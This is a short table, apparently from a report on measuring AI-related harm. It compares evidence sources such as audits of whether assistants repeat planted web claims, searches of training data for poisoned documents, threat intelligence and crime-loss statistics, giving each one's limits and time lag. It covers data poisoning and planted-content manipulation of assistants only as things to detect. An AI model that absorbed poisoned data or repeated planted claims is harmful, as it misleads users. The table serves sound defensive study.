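| Audit of AI answers | Do assistants repeat planted claims? | Researchers choose unusual questions | Days to weeks | Wrong answers that appear only when the planted pages are available |
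| Search of training data | Did poisoned documents get in? | Outsiders can search only public data | Weeks, for the developer | Matches in the data, and different answers from a model trained without them |
| Threat intelligence | What are real attackers doing? | Investigators see only those they catch | Days to months after the activity | The same new method in several independent sets of records |
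| Crime and loss figures | How much damage is there? | Victims don't report crimes or don't recognise AI | A year or more | Losses rising where attackers adopted AI but not in similar places where they didn't |
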